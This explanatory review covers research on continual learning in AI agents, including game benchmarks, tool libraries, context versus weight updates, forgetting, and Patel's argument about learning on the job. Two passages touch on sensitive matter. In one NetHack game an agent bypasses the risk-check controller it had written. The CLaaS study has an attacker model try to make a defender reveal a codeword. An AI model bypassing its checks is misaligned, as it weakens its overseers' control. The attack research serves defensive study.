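The changing games help distinguish an agent that has learned a rule from one that has memorised an answer. In one run of Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of the five episodes, even though the king sometimes refused it. In SynergyCorp, Opus 5 learned which objects on a boss's desk predicted the actions that boss would like, and used this with bosses it had never met. Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. In the tenth episode, Opus 5 scored 137 points and Sonnet 5 scored 67.

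Li and colleagues also ran the changing games with the setting held fixed. Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the setting stayed the same and by 2.2 when it changed. Opus 5 improved by 4.1 and 3.5. Much of what Sonnet 5 learned was therefore specific to one setting, while most of what Opus 5 learned also applied in others.

An agent can also draw too broad a rule from its experience. In GemForge, players combine ingredients into gems and then fuse the gems into more valuable ones. One agent used EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions between episodes. After the agent fused jade with opal and got worthless slag, EvoTest rewrote the instructions to forbid fusing any gems of that level or the next, including combinations the agent hadn't tried. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 points in a game where 791 was possible.

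A full record would have shown that only one combination had failed. Averaged over the three models, keeping the full record produced a larger gain (11.4) than Reflexion (10.0), EvoTest (6.2) or two other methods that summarised experience. Similarly, in Continual Learning Bench, dedicated memory systems did not reliably beat plain history.

### Comparison with human players

Li and colleagues had between 21 and 30 college students play each game, without AI tools or code. They report that the top human players reached higher peak scores than any agent:

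| Players | Peak score | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |

The researchers chose the top groups separately for each game, based on peak scores. The "best student" is therefore a composite of up to 20 people, each selected from more than 20 players after the results were in. The agents' scores are averages over three trials, with no such selection. The average student had a lower peak score than 30 of the 31 combinations of model and method, including all three that carried nothing over. The results show that some people can beat the agents at particular games, but not that people generally learn these games better.

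The best students did especially well when they had to find a new strategy. The best GemForge player scored 99.9, compared with peak scores of 50.1 for Opus 5.5 and 38.0 for Astra. Agents did better at long sequences of steps and precise calculations. In Model Auditor, where players test an unfamiliar machine and predict its outputs, Opus 5 wrote programs to work out the rules. One of the two best human players ran 40 tests in the first episode and none in the last.

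People also varied their play more. In the fixed games, consecutive episodes had an average similarity of 0.54 for the top three students and 0.66 for agents using Opus 5. After a drop in score, the students immediately beat all their earlier results 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. But the students' figure comes from only 39 drops, and some of the agents had no memory of earlier episodes, so they could not deliberately try something different.

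### Starting each game with only a library

The OpenCode agents kept one session going throughout a trial, so their gains don't show that learning can persist across sessions. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, tested this directly. Their agents began every game with an empty context and could use only a library of files from earlier rounds. In chess, each round worked like this:

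1. **Play.** The agent plays 16 training games against Stockfish, a chess program whose strength the researchers can adjust.
2. **Reflect.** The same model receives the records of those games and edits its library, which can contain Python tools, strategies and notes.
3. **Check.** The harness tests whether the new files load and run. If they don't, the model gets another try.
4. **Start afresh.** New copies of the agent, with empty contexts, receive the updated library and play the next games.

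After each update, the agent also plays held-out games. The model is never given these games or their results when it reflects. Some are against opponents about as strong as those in training, and others are against stronger ones.

The agents had more than wins and losses to learn from. In the chess training games, a stronger version of Stockfish evaluated every move the agent made and marked its mistakes, and the agent received this feedback after each game.

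### Results in chess, Go and Hex

In the harder of two chess conditions, Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5% in held-out games with an empty library. Over the last five of 20 rounds, it averaged 73.3%, or 44 of 60 possible points, with a draw counting as half a point. Opus 5 rose from 25.0% to 66.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about as much as Fable 5, rising from near zero to 36.9%.

The researchers also used small versions of Go and Hex. In Go on a 5×5 board, Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80%. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, Sol rose from 40% to 77.5% on a 6×6 board.

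Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. Fable 5's score against the stronger Go program rose from 0% to 50%. Sol was an exception in Hex, where its score against stronger opponents rose from 28.1% to 78.1%, a larger gain than it made against the usual ones.

Some agents got worse. Claude Opus 4.8 improved in Hex but fell in Go from 40% to between 10% and 25%. Opus 5 improved substantially in Go until the last round, when a mistake in one of its tools caused a sharp drop. A saved tool can help or, if it has a bug, harm an agent's play in every later game.

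These gains are good evidence that a model with frozen weights can keep an improvement across sessions, since new copies of the agent had only the files to work with. They don't show that the agent became a better learner in general, because the researchers didn't test whether a library built for one game helped with another.

### Results in NetHack

NetHack is a much longer game in which the player explores a dungeon and sees only part of it at a time. Singh and colleagues gave six models ten new games in each round, for 40 rounds of updates. The agents used the Claude Code or Codex harness and had an expert guide to the game from the start. These are their approximate average scores:

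| Model | First three rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 700 | 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 680 | 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 570 | 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 210 | 120 |

Only Opus 5.5 showed a statistically reliable rise. One of its improvements involved prayer, which heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. Opus 5.5 had written a controller that blocked risky prayers, but in an early game it bypassed the controller, prayed anyway and died with 576 points. It then added a rule to pray only through the controller. In a later game, the controller allowed a prayer when the character had 8 of its 94 hit points left. The prayer healed the character, and Opus 5.5 went on to score 25,822.

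Sol's decline is surprising given its success in the board games. In one game, its route planner treated an open door as a wall, so the agent concluded there was no way out of that part of the dungeon and finished with 119 points. Opus 5.5's controller also got stuck at the door, but the agent found another way through it and eventually scored 15,718.

The amount of code in a library doesn't explain these differences. After ten rounds, Opus 5 had three times as much tool code as Opus 5.5 but scored far lower. The results are also noisy. Each model had only one series of rounds, and in Opus 5.5's tenth round, three of the ten games produced 69% of the points.

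### Improvement per dollar

Singh and colleagues call an agent's efficiency at turning experience into better play its plasticity. If $S_0$ is its held-out score at the start, $S_T$ its score after $T$ rounds, and $C_T$ the cost of learning up to that point, then its average plasticity is

$$P_T = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T}.$$

The cost covers the training games and the reflection, but not the held-out games. If an agent spends $500 on learning and improves from 30% to 70%, its plasticity is 80 points per $1,000. If it then spends another $500 without improving, its plasticity falls to 40, although it plays as well as before. To avoid this, the researchers fit a curve to the scores for their main measure and stop counting once the agent has made 90% of its estimated total improvement.

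On this measure, Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 in the three board games combined, Opus 5 gained 233, and Fable 5 only 57. Yet Fable 5 reached the highest level of play. (An agent can't gain 298 points on a 100-point scale, but it can gain 30 points for about $100.)

Plasticity resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, but it doesn't account for what the system already knew. A model that knows a lot about chess programming may therefore appear to learn quickly from play. Plasticity also depends on what developers charge, so halving a model's price would double its plasticity without changing how it learns.

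### Missing, unused and inadequate tools

When an agent made a mistake, Singh and colleagues checked whether its library contained anything that addressed the problem and, if so, whether the agent used it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the players, made these judgements from the game records. In chess, the weaker learners often did not use their libraries. Luna used nothing from its library in about 98% of the decisions where something in it was relevant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used nothing in about 87%. For Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol, the figure was between 2% and 6%.

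Those four agents made fewer mistakes, but 83% to 99% of the mistakes they still made happened while they were using a relevant tool or note. The researchers couldn't tell whether the tool was inadequate or the agent used it badly. In Go and Hex, missing, unused and ineffective tools each accounted for some of the failures.

GPT-5.5 recorded a lesson in its chess library without benefiting from it. The library's notes and code contained warnings against capturing a certain pawn early with a knight. But its list of prepared opening moves still included the capture, and the program used that list before running its safety checks. So the agent kept making the mistake even as the warnings accumulated.

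Luna's notes harmed its play. Each agent could call the model only 64 times per chess game, and Luna had lost games by running out of calls. Its notes eventually included a rule to save calls by playing the first legal move on the list. In one game, following this rule gave away a knight and later allowed checkmate.

### Experience or extra computation?

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate the benefit of experience from the benefit of the extra computation used to analyse games and build tools. This limitation matters most in chess. Sol at first chose its moves without a chess engine (a program that searches ahead for good moves), then wrote one after the first round. It could probably have written the engine without playing at all, because chess programming is a well-known subject.

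Building a tool can make a large difference even when a model has very little experience. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model received the rules of a game and some sample play, and wrote a program that simulated it. In Connect Four, the program combined with a standard search method beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1.

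*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage in games that keep running while the agent thinks. The model revised a game-playing program between attempts, with at most eight attempts of one minute each. On 20 of 31 tasks, the program did better than the same model playing directly. But this comparison counted the best program from each run, and the gain could have come from the feedback, the extra time to think, or the speed at which a program can act.

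But some of what the chess agents saved must have come from experience. Fable 5 once received no points for a game because it reached a limit of 300 moves, counting both sides' moves, which the instructions to players didn't mention. Fable 5 then changed its engine to value draws more highly as the limit approached. Sol's engine kept a list of bad moves from its training games, including an early queen move that Stockfish had rated as bad. When the same position came up in a held-out game, the engine chose a different move. After the researchers removed that entry from the list, later versions of the engine went back to the bad move. This shows that the saved experience changed the agent's play, but only in that exact position.

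Studies of other tasks have used controls that rule out some alternative explanations:

- **Extra text.** *VibeMemBench* (2026) replaced coding agents' saved experience with an irrelevant passage about a woman who likes cooking dumplings. None of the three models improved, so merely adding text to the prompt did not help.
- **Extra computation.** Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, re-examined LEGO-Prover, the system that saves lemmas. With GPT-4o and the same number of attempts, it solved 29.3% of a set of problems and a simpler method solved 23.1%. But each of its attempts cost about six times as much. With equal budgets, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8%, so almost all its advantage disappeared.
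- **Work already done.** *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) erased agents' context and notes halfway through research and programming tasks but kept their current solutions. On a scale from 0 to 1, retaining the experience improved the next version by between 0.04 and 0.15 for six models and made it slightly worse for a seventh. This leaves out whatever the agents had already built into their solutions.

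The objection about computation applies less to the invented games. However long a model thinks about SynergyCorp, it can't work out that stealing lunches leads to promotion, because only the game contains that information. To address the objection for chess, the researchers would need a control in which the model gets the same budget to build a library but no records of games, results or marked mistakes. Its agents would then play the same held-out games.

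If $S_0$ is the score with an empty library, $S_B$ the score with a library built without experience, and $S_E$ the score with a library built from experience, the total improvement splits into two parts:

$$S_E - S_0 = (S_B - S_0) + (S_E - S_B).$$

The first part is the gain from the extra computation and the second is the gain from experience. In hard chess, Fable 5 improved by $73.3 - 37.5 = 35.8$ points. If the control scored 65%, computation would account for 27.5 of those points and experience for 8.3. If it scored 40%, experience would account for 33.3. Under the definition used here, only the gain from experience counts as learning in deployment, although both gains would last from one session to the next.

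The control would need a rule about self-play, because a model that writes a chess engine can run the engine against itself and learn from the results, even if it never sees a game against Stockfish.

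## Updating context against updating weights on the same tasks

None of the agents in those games changed its weights, so the results can't show whether the agents would have learned more with weight updates. Mirtaheri and colleagues, at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, directly compared context updates with weight updates in November 2026. They gave one model the same tasks in the same order and varied whether it kept its experience in its context, its weights, or both.

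### 109 tasks in four environments

The model was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights. Its tasks came from four environments:

- 22 bugs to fix in Xarray, a Python library
- 21 errands in a simulated set of apps, such as sorting holiday photos into folders
- 22 measurements of temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory
- 44 faulty queries to repair, all for one financial database

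The model went through each environment's tasks in five random orders. It made 16 separate attempts at each task, and the researchers scored these before it could learn anything from that task, so the score measures what earlier tasks taught it. The model then learned from its attempts and the grader's feedback, and made one or two more rounds of attempts for experience, which didn't count toward the score. The researchers compared every method with a stateless baseline.

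To update the context, the harness added transcripts of earlier attempts, with their feedback, up to a limit of about 76,000 tokens. The best of four versions kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding transcripts once it reached the limit.

### How the two weight-update methods work

Both methods leave the main model alone and train a LoRA adapter. The first is a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization):

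1. The model makes 16 attempts at the same task, and the grader gives each a reward.
2. The method subtracts the average reward from each attempt's own reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
3. Training adjusts the adapter so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successes and less likely to write what it wrote in the failures. A limit keeps any one update from changing these probabilities too far.

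If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO also never uses the written feedback, only the reward.

The second method, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), has the model learn from a copy of itself that receives a hint:

1. The model makes an attempt. Suppose it reads electronics prices as dollars and gets an answer a hundred times too large.
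2. The copy receives the same task along with a successful attempt from the same round or, if there was none, the feedback on the failed one.
3. The copy goes through the original attempt and calculates, at each point, what it would probably have written next given the hint. After the price column, it might now favour "divide by 100".
4. Training moves the model's own probabilities, without the hint, towards the copy's.

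SDPO can therefore correct a particular step, while GRPO only raises or lowers the probability of steps the model actually took.

### Context gave the larger gain

These are the average success rates, in per cent, with the best context method used throughout:

| Environment | No learning | Context | GRPO | Context and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xarray bugs | 13.4 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| App errands | 57.7 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
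| Laboratory | 15.6 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 58.1 |
| Database | 28.5 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Mean | 28.8 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 |

Context alone added 20.6 points, and GRPO alone added 8.2. Together they added 22.8, well below their sum of 28.8, so the model could also get much of what it learned through GRPO from its transcripts. SDPO alone scored 27.1%, slightly worse than no learning.

Using both routes scored only 2.2 points higher than using context alone, with standard errors of about a point on each score. GRPO helped more when the context was less well chosen. When the context also included failed attempts, the score was 43.5% with fixed weights and 49.8% with GRPO, and the gain appeared in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. But leaving out the failures raised the score almost as much, to 49.4%, without any training.

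The database was the only environment where GRPO alone did about as well as updating context, and each method added less than five points there. It had twice as many tasks as the other environments, which gave GRPO more practice.

### Fewer searches, fewer checks

Transcripts saved the model from looking up the same things again. In the app errands, its searches of the documentation fell almost to zero, and its attempts became shorter in all four environments. But it also began to skip checks that each new task required. On the last database task in one of the orders, all 16 attempts by the unadapted model queried the database before submitting an answer, while none of the 16 attempts with transcripts did. (All 32 answers were wrong.)

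GRPO restored much of the checking but not the searches. One errand was to split a $119 electricity bill equally between four people, including the one who had paid it. In its first attempt with transcripts alone, the model found the three roommates, requested $31.25 from each, and submitted. In its first attempt with both transcripts and GRPO, it calculated the correct share of $29.75, requested that from each roommate, and read back all three requests before submitting. All 16 attempts with both succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 with transcripts alone.

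Mirtaheri and colleagues warn that they haven't shown the checks caused the higher scores. On another database task, the model with transcripts and GRPO queried the database every time but succeeded in only 2 of 16 attempts, while the model with transcripts and SDPO never queried it and succeeded in 6. They also didn't try telling the model to check its work, and a line in the prompt might have restored the checking without new weights.

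To test what the weights had retained, the researchers took agents that had learned both ways and removed either the transcripts or the adapter. On the Xarray bugs, one agent fixed 43.8% with both, 32.1% with only the adapter, and 23.6% with only the transcripts. The adapter may have mattered more there because the context had room for very few of the Xarray tasks. On the app errands, the transcripts alone preserved most of the performance, while the adapter alone did worse than no learning. The agents had already practised on all these tasks, so the adapter may have stored some specific answers.

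### New domains, changed facts and chains of actions

Each environment in that study stayed the same. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tested eight methods on several kinds of change, mostly with Qwen3-8B. The model learned in stages, and after each stage the researchers also tested it on material from earlier and later stages.

The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. GEPA, which keeps the weights fixed and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, improved the finance results by almost 40%, but those results fell nearly back to their starting level after the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the weights on new examples while holding the model close to its earlier behaviour, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three domains.

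**Changed facts.** The researchers collected facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, along with facts that hadn't. In the first test, several methods seemed to damage the unchanged facts. SDFT's score on them fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. But many of the "changes" were only reformatted text. When the researchers filtered these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the damage disappeared. SDFT then neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. GRPO and the study's version of SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. (This SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, so it isn't the method described above.)

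In the slow-drift task, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse, probably because luck determined so many of its rewards. SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on future years. But each year had only 50 test reports, and few future years remained by the end of the sequence. With one year left, a 12-point lead over guessing would be less than two standard errors.

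Tasks in a simulated Gmail required chains of actions in which each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. Giving a 32-billion-weight model a playbook of written advice raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training Qwen3-8B on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40%. The two results came from different models and different sources of experience, so they don't show which method is better.

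GEPA's failure in finance is weaker evidence than it looks for the study's conclusion that prompt-based methods alone are usually insufficient. GEPA keeps a single set of instructions and edits it at each stage, so instructions for biology could replace those for finance. A harness could have saved the finance instructions in a file and reloaded them for finance questions, which would have restored the earlier performance exactly. On the changed facts, GEPA learned more than any other method in the first test by writing the new facts into its instructions, though its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The share-price results support the conclusion more strongly. GEPA added only generic advice about financial analysis, and both GEPA and ACE, the other prompt-based method, got worse at predicting future years.

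### Why new training erases old knowledge

Weights are vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting because the same weights take part in many different answers. Suppose a model has two weights and predicts

$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 .$$

A linear model with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ starts with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, so it correctly answers 2 for the input $(1, 1)$. It then has to learn that the answer for $(1, 0)$ is 3. Gradient descent on this new example changes only $w_1$, because $x_2$ is zero, and it stops when $w_1 = 3$. The new answer is now right, but the answer for $(1, 1)$ has changed from 2 to 4. Training on both examples together would find $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$, which give the correct answer for both.

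Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a language model with 1.3 billion weights forgot as it learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight and by 71% with a LoRA adapter. Their own method added a pool of a million memory slots and, for each fact, changed only the few hundred slots that the fact used unusually heavily. With this method, the model learned as many of the new facts, but its score fell by only 11%.

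Forgetting isn't always so severe. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained a model on official clinical guidelines. Its score on questions about them rose from 66.3% to 86.3%, while its average on five unrelated tests fell by 4.7 points. With a LoRA adapter, that average fell by about 6 points. Training on a large, varied body of text probably causes less forgetting than training on isolated facts one at a time.

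Protecting old knowledge can also limit new learning. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the memory-slot method on a model with half a billion weights. The model gained 2.5 points on a medical exam and changed by only about a point on two measures of forgetting. Ordinary training and LoRA gained more on the exam but forgot more.

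Keeping the weights fixed doesn't eliminate interference between tasks. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) mathematically analyzes a model that reads several tasks in one context. Examples of the other tasks shift its answers on the current one, especially if the tasks are similar, and a longer context doesn't fully prevent this. A harness can remove the distracting examples from the context, but there is no simple way to delete one lesson from a set of weights.

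### A task where weight updates won

The best result for weight updates comes from a task about following rules under pressure. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, gave Qwen3-8B sets of rules such as never revealing a codeword and always replying in formal English. A second model tried to make it break one, with up to three messages per scenario, and adjusted its attacks to what had worked. The defender met 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20. These are the percentages of attacks it resisted:

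| Method | Scenarios it hadn't met yet | All scenarios, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 |
| Context | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 75.2 |

The final scores include scenarios the model had trained on, so the first column is better evidence of a general skill. SDPO's 61.2% in that column is still more than twice the score from updating context.

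The context method in this comparison was weak, though. It had room for 20,000 tokens and recorded the attacker's messages, the verdicts and the feedback, but not the defender's own replies. The model therefore never saw an example of a successful defence. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' study, transcripts of complete successful attempts worked best. Another explanation, from Fallah and colleagues, is that the attacker needs to find only one weakness while the defender has to obey every rule, and each scenario combines the rules in a new way. Old attacks may then be little help against new ones. Giving a frozen model a full record of good defences would test the two explanations more fairly.

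SDPO was the best method here but the worst in Mirtaheri and colleagues' study. The hint may explain the difference. On a task that requires exploration, a copy of the model that has already seen the answer doesn't need to explore, so it may teach the model to skip searches and checks. A defender only has to write a good reply, and the hint shows more directly what was wrong with the last one.

### The same facts in context and in training

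The two routes also differ in what a model can do with the facts it is given. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same invented facts, supplied either in its context or as training data. One set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The model had to pick the right name given only the description.

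The model was almost always right when the facts were in its context, but after training on them it was almost always wrong and did worse than guessing. The training sentences about these celebrities always put the name first. When tested, the trained model's answers favored other names, which it had been trained to write after a description. It had learned to produce certain words in a certain order and could make little use of the fact when that order was reversed.

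The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger structure, such as a hierarchy of animals and their properties, because related facts gave the model other ways to reach the answer. Some inferences about new categories remained hard whether the facts were placed in the context or trained into the weights.

The researchers found a remedy that combines the two methods. They had a model read the facts in context and write out what followed from them, including the reversed versions, then added these sentences to the training data. Training on the larger set worked as well as putting the facts in context, and sometimes better. So the weights could store the knowledge in a form that the model could use flexibly, but a model first had to work out the consequences in context.

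### Moving context into weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if it were still reading a text that is no longer there. In the notation used earlier, the aim is to change the weights $\theta$ so that the model without the context $c$ matches a teacher that has it:

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c).$$

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied this to lessons a model wrote for itself. Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems without seeing the right answers and noted what it had learned from each. A student copy of the model then tried new problems without the notes. A teacher copy, which had the notes, calculated the probability that it would have written each word of the student's answer. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

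The model solved 75.0% of test problems at first, 77.6% with the notes in its context, and 79.7% without notes after distillation. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, a smaller model went from 6.3% to 20.2% with notes and to 26.5% after distillation. Neither model did much worse on an unrelated instruction-following test. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because it also involved thousands of practice attempts that the model with notes didn't have.

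*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extends the method to deployed models. The developer extracts lessons from records of their use and distils them into the weights, without needing access to the user's systems. Dorovatas and colleagues make a similar proposal, and want such consolidation to produce general abilities rather than a memorised copy of the notes. This distinction would matter for the database agent. If training taught it to divide every electronics price by 100, it would make mistakes at the next company, which a note kept in the first company's folder wouldn't cause.

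Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use, using the input as training data. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model trains to predict the next word as it reads a long text, which compresses what it has read into its weights. Earlier training prepares the weights to learn quickly from the text. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the model ran 2.7 times faster than one using full attention, which refers back to all the earlier text for each new word.

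Like In-place TTT, most test-time training methods reset the weights before the next input or task, and they store information from text that would fit in a large enough context. The main argument for them is that they use fewer computing resources than a context that large.

### Small models and short streams

None of these comparisons used a leading model. A stronger model might learn more from its transcripts, as the better note-taking of recent Claude models suggests, and have less to gain from training. But it might also learn more from each weight update. Qwen3.5-9B also ran without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, it could have checked its answers even with fixed weights.

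The length of the streams could favour either context or weight updates. By the end of the Xarray tasks, the versions that also kept failures had room for only about three to six of the 21 earlier tasks. A context of a million tokens is 13 times larger, so it could have held all of them. But 21 tasks give reinforcement learning little to learn from. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried two longer streams, of 32 programming tasks and 64 database tasks. Adding GRPO to context raised success by 6.4 and 4.3 points, more than the 2.2 points in the main study, but they ran each stream in only one order. Nobody has made this comparison over thousands of tasks, where the transcripts would not fit in any current context.

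GRPO also had two advantages that are rare in real work, 32 attempts at every task and an automatic grader to judge each one. An employee can't send a client many versions of the same email and learn from the replies. Fallah and colleagues left GRPO out for this reason and used methods that can learn from a single attempt, though they still had an automatic grader.

These studies show that weight updates can help, and that on some tasks they help small models more than particular uses of context do. Showing that learning must change the weights would require a task that training can teach a model but that no capable model can learn through context and files. Resisting adaptive attacks is the nearest candidate so far, but no study has strongly tested whether models can learn it through context and files.

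### Testing a model that keeps changing

Changing weights after release would also complicate safety testing. Many methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single, unchanging model, as Stephanie Chan pointed out in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at ICML in 2026. Test results from June may not hold in July if the model has since trained on its users' work. If every customer has a separate adapter, the developer has a separate model to test for each customer.

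Training can also change behaviour unrelated to the new material. In the study of Brazilian clinical guidelines, the LoRA adapters' largest losses were on an instruction-following test, where scores fell by 11 and 14 points. Notes can change a model's behaviour too, but a developer can read them, delete them and return to the model that passed the tests. A developer can also restore saved weights, but has to test a new version again to see what it has learned.

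## Learning a job: the argument from the new employee

The experiments so far gave an agent at most a few hundred tasks. The best-known argument that AI needs to keep learning is about a new employee who is of limited use for the first few weeks but hard to replace six months later. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, made this argument in June 2025, and much of the later debate responds to him.

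### Patel's argument

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, reports spending probably more than a hundred hours building tools from language models for his podcast. He wanted them to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which impressed him. But they stayed at five, while his human editors had become extremely good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

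1. People are valuable at work mainly because they improve. Over months they build up context, study their own failures and find small efficiencies.
2. A deployed model doesn't improve in this way. It may get better during a session, but it starts the next one from the same point.
3. Written instructions can't make up the difference, because much of what a worker learns is tacit, meaning that the worker can't fully put it into words.
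4. So a model that can't learn on the job may do many parts of a job, but it can't replace most white-collar workers.

Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away.

Patel supports the third premise with an example. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that a teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student will succeed, however good the instructions become. Patel thinks users who keep rewriting a model's prompt are teaching this way.

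Without this premise, the argument would show only that a worker's experience has to persist, which a folder of notes might achieve. The saxophone example is meant to show that notes are not enough.

The argument is about employment, so someone could accept all of it and still call a frozen model generally intelligent. Patel comes close to doing so himself when, in the same essay, he attributes a coding agent's success to "baby general intelligence". The argument applies to AGI only if AGI is defined in terms of jobs, as Patel defined it six months later, when he described it as something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely.

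### The macrophage and the revised argument

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds a dilemma for people who expect AGI soon. AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because teaching a common skill once can be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. People can learn at work, but we still send them to school. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs also depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

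Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist, whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to classify such images. Patel argues that a laboratory can't build a training pipeline for every such small judgement, especially when the next laboratory prepares its slides differently. A new employee needs only some slides and a few corrections to learn the task.

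A frozen model might do the job with the same slides and corrections in its context. A laboratory could save fifty labelled images and show them to the model every morning, so nobody would have to describe a macrophage in words. The laboratory would have to test whether the model then judges new slides as well as the biologist does, and the answer may differ from one kind of judgement to another.

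Patel also expected companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He compared this gradual progress to that of in-context learning, which has improved gradually since GPT-3. Even after significant progress on continual learning, he expected models in 2030 to still lack other things they need to automate all knowledge work. So he treats learning on the job as necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

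### Saving the whole session

Patel's own experience suggests an objection to his third premise. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote each paragraph and showed the model his version. After about four paragraphs, its suggestions were good. He complains that this subtle understanding of his style disappeared when the session ended.

The model's weights presumably didn't change during that session, so whatever it had learned about Patel's style was in the context. If he reloaded the complete context the next day, the model's suggestions would be as good as before. A frozen model can pass on a skill in a way that a saxophonist can't, because everything it has learned since training is in material that a harness can copy exactly, even if nobody could summarise it.

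In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggests collecting good examples of Patel's rewriting and starting each session with them. He also questions the saxophone example, arguing that the teacher of a language model can supply hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, build tools for the student, and send in the same student in the same mental state as often as necessary. He is confident that, with enough work and the right equipment, he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly.

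In the robot case, the skill is in a program instead of the model, which works if somebody can specify or measure good performance. It's harder to see what program would capture which jokes a podcast host likes to keep.

Saving everything also stops working when the record outgrows the context. Suppose an AI editor produces 100,000 tokens of drafts and corrections each working day. A context of a million tokens is full after ten days, and after six months (about 125 working days) the record is 12.5 million tokens long. The harness then has to summarise the record or select parts of it. Hou and colleagues warn that summaries can lose the reason for an improvement, and Patel has seen this happen with Claude Code, which would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together. Mowshowitz suggests writing the reason in a comment beside the code, where the model will read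 it whenever it considers a change.

A comment can record a lesson that has one reason and applies in one place. Other lessons become clear only across hundreds of corrections, because each one shows little by itself. A human editor may absorb these lessons without noticing, but a model that can reread only a few dozen corrections at a time has to find the pattern and write it down, or choose examples that convey it. This is the strongest remaining form of the tacit-skill premise, and the previous studies hardly tested it because they used short series of tasks.

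Mowshowitz also thinks that Patel underestimates how long human learning takes. Many employees aren't profitable for years, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and years of residency. A hundred hours spent on a set of AI tools is little by comparison. This counts against the claim that nobody could make the models of 2025 useful, but it doesn't show that the models could learn as people do.

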